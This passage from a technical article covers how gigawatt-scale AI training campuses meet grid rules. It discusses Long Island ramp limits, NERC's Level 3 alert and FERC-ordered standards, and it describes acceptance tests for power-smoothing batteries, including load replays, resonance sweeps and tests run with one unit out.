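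Another Long Island rule would be harder for a gigawatt site to meet. In normal operation, power may not change by more than 20 MW in any minute. At that rate, a campus smoothed to a steady 750 MW would need 37.5 minutes to shut down a job. Batteries would have to absorb 234 MWh, starting at 750 MW, three times the power they need for smoothing. Burning the same energy with filler would cost about $14,000, so filler is clearly the better choice for a planned stop, even though it is far too expensive to use in every training step.

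### NERC's Level 3 alert

In May 2026, power companies had to respond to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a Level 3 alert about data centers and similar loads. NERC reserves Level 3, its highest category, for issues it considers critical to the reliability of the main grid, and its board has to approve each Level 3 alert (EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*).

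The alert doesn't bind data center owners directly. It is addressed to six groups registered with NERC. Texas RE, the regional reliability body, lists them as transmission planners, planning coordinators, transmission owners, balancing authorities, reliability coordinators and transmission operators. These groups had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report by 3 August. *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026), from New York's reliability council, NYSRC, lists seven essential actions and 33 questions. Companies must reply, but the alert's wording is that they "should consider" the actions.

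The alert will reach data center owners mostly as requests from their utility. In it, NERC asks power companies to collect data on each site's highest and lowest load and on how much power goes to computing and to cooling. It also asks them to install fault recorders, change the criteria for when a load needs a reliability study, and develop commissioning procedures that include tests at full and minimal load (Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks*).

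NERC doesn't seem to have published a summary of the August replies, so it is unclear how many companies have taken the seven actions. Binding rules are still coming. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file at least one reliability standard for computing loads by the end of 2026, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026).

The proposed standards, which would place duties on qualifying data centers themselves, passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A developer signing a contract now should therefore settle who pays for any changes the final standards require.

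### Testing before the equipment reaches the site

Part of the acceptance test can take place in a laboratory, where a failure does little damage. The manufacturer can connect one smoothing unit to a programmable load, replay a recording from a real training job and compare the power on both sides of the unit. In Texas, ERCOT (2026) describes a hardware test for UPS converters and their computing load that includes voltage dips and a sweep through frequencies below 60 hertz. The test is meant to show that the simulation model of the converter is accurate, which matters because nobody can safely try every fault on a working campus.

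The National Laboratory of the Rockies, the US government laboratory formerly called NREL, can support this work. Its researchers published a detailed data center model in August 2026, which Tang and colleagues cite. At its Flatirons campus in Colorado, the laboratory also has large converters that imitate a grid, so engineers can expose megawatt-scale equipment to disturbances without using a real grid. A test there can show how a unit behaves, but not how hundreds of units behave together or how a particular turbine shaft responds.

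### Replaying a recorded load on site

The site's own computers are usually the best load for the site test. Software can make the GPUs follow a recorded power profile by switching arithmetic on and off, whereas ordinary load banks (large heaters used to test generators) often change too slowly. If the site's first training job doesn't exist yet, a recording from a similar cluster will do. PSEG Long Island accepts a recording from a similar site or a scaled-down version, and requires at least 600 seconds of recording for each normal way of operating.

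A battery's charge can drift over several hours, so a ten-minute test is too short and at least one run should last a full working day. The test should also include a job start, several checkpoints and a sudden stop from full power. The site needs fast recorders on both sides of the smoothing equipment.

The contract should specify the maximum power swing, in megawatts, that may remain at a named point, and how to measure it. A requirement such as "reduces fluctuations by 95%" is not good enough, because the example campus would still swing by 25 MW.

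### Checking each resonance

A replay may miss a natural frequency of the shaft that the next job excites, so the test also needs a small, steady oscillation at each torsional frequency on the manufacturer's list. Because the shaft's response is proportional to the size of the oscillation, engineers can use a very small one and scale up the result. In Tang and colleagues' model, a 0.1 MW oscillation at the 22.39 hertz mode would produce an alternating torque of just under 1% of the rated value.

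The peaks are narrow, so the frequency has to change in small steps. A sweep from 22.1 to 22.7 hertz in steps of 0.02 hertz, with 20 seconds at each, takes about 10 minutes. Twenty seconds is long enough for the vibration at this mode to build up almost fully. The modes near 30 hertz are too narrow and build up too slowly for such a sweep. For those, it is more practical to measure how much of the oscillation gets through the smoothing equipment, then calculate the torque.

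Engineers should repeat the sweep at several load levels, because the electrical system's natural frequencies can change with load. They should also raise the load slowly to its maximum without adding oscillation. A test at half load would have missed the 23 hertz oscillation in Texas.

### Repeating the test with one unit out

Suppose ten battery units of 25 MW each smooth the example campus's power demand. If one fails, the other nine can flatten a swing of only 450 MW, which leaves 50 MW, or five times ERCOT's proposed limit. The campus could install an eleventh unit, or it could raise its power floor from 500 to 550 MW when a unit fails, which would reduce the swing to 450 MW. Raising the floor would cost about $1,500 an hour in electricity, which is cheap for a repair that takes a day or two.

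The test should switch off one battery unit during a replay, then one generator, then the central controller and its communication links. Losing a generator makes the remaining ones carry more of any swing that gets through. Switching off the controller shows whether the battery units keep smoothing the swings on their own or all stop at once.

On Long Island, failed smoothing can black out the whole site, because the rules require a relay that disconnects the site immediately if its swings exceed a limit over the averaging period. That period is 10 seconds for fast swings and a minute for slow ones. A one-hour disconnection would cost about $1.8 million by the earlier estimate for a single large training job. The backup therefore has to take over within 10 seconds, and the test should measure how long that takes.

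A passing test result remains valid only while the load stays similar to the one tested. PSEG Long Island requires 60 days' notice of any change that could affect a site's performance under its rules, explicitly including changes to computing algorithms. That is hard for a company that changes its training software every week. Operators can often avoid the problem by testing the widest range of step lengths and power swings they expect to use, then setting the software to stay within that range.
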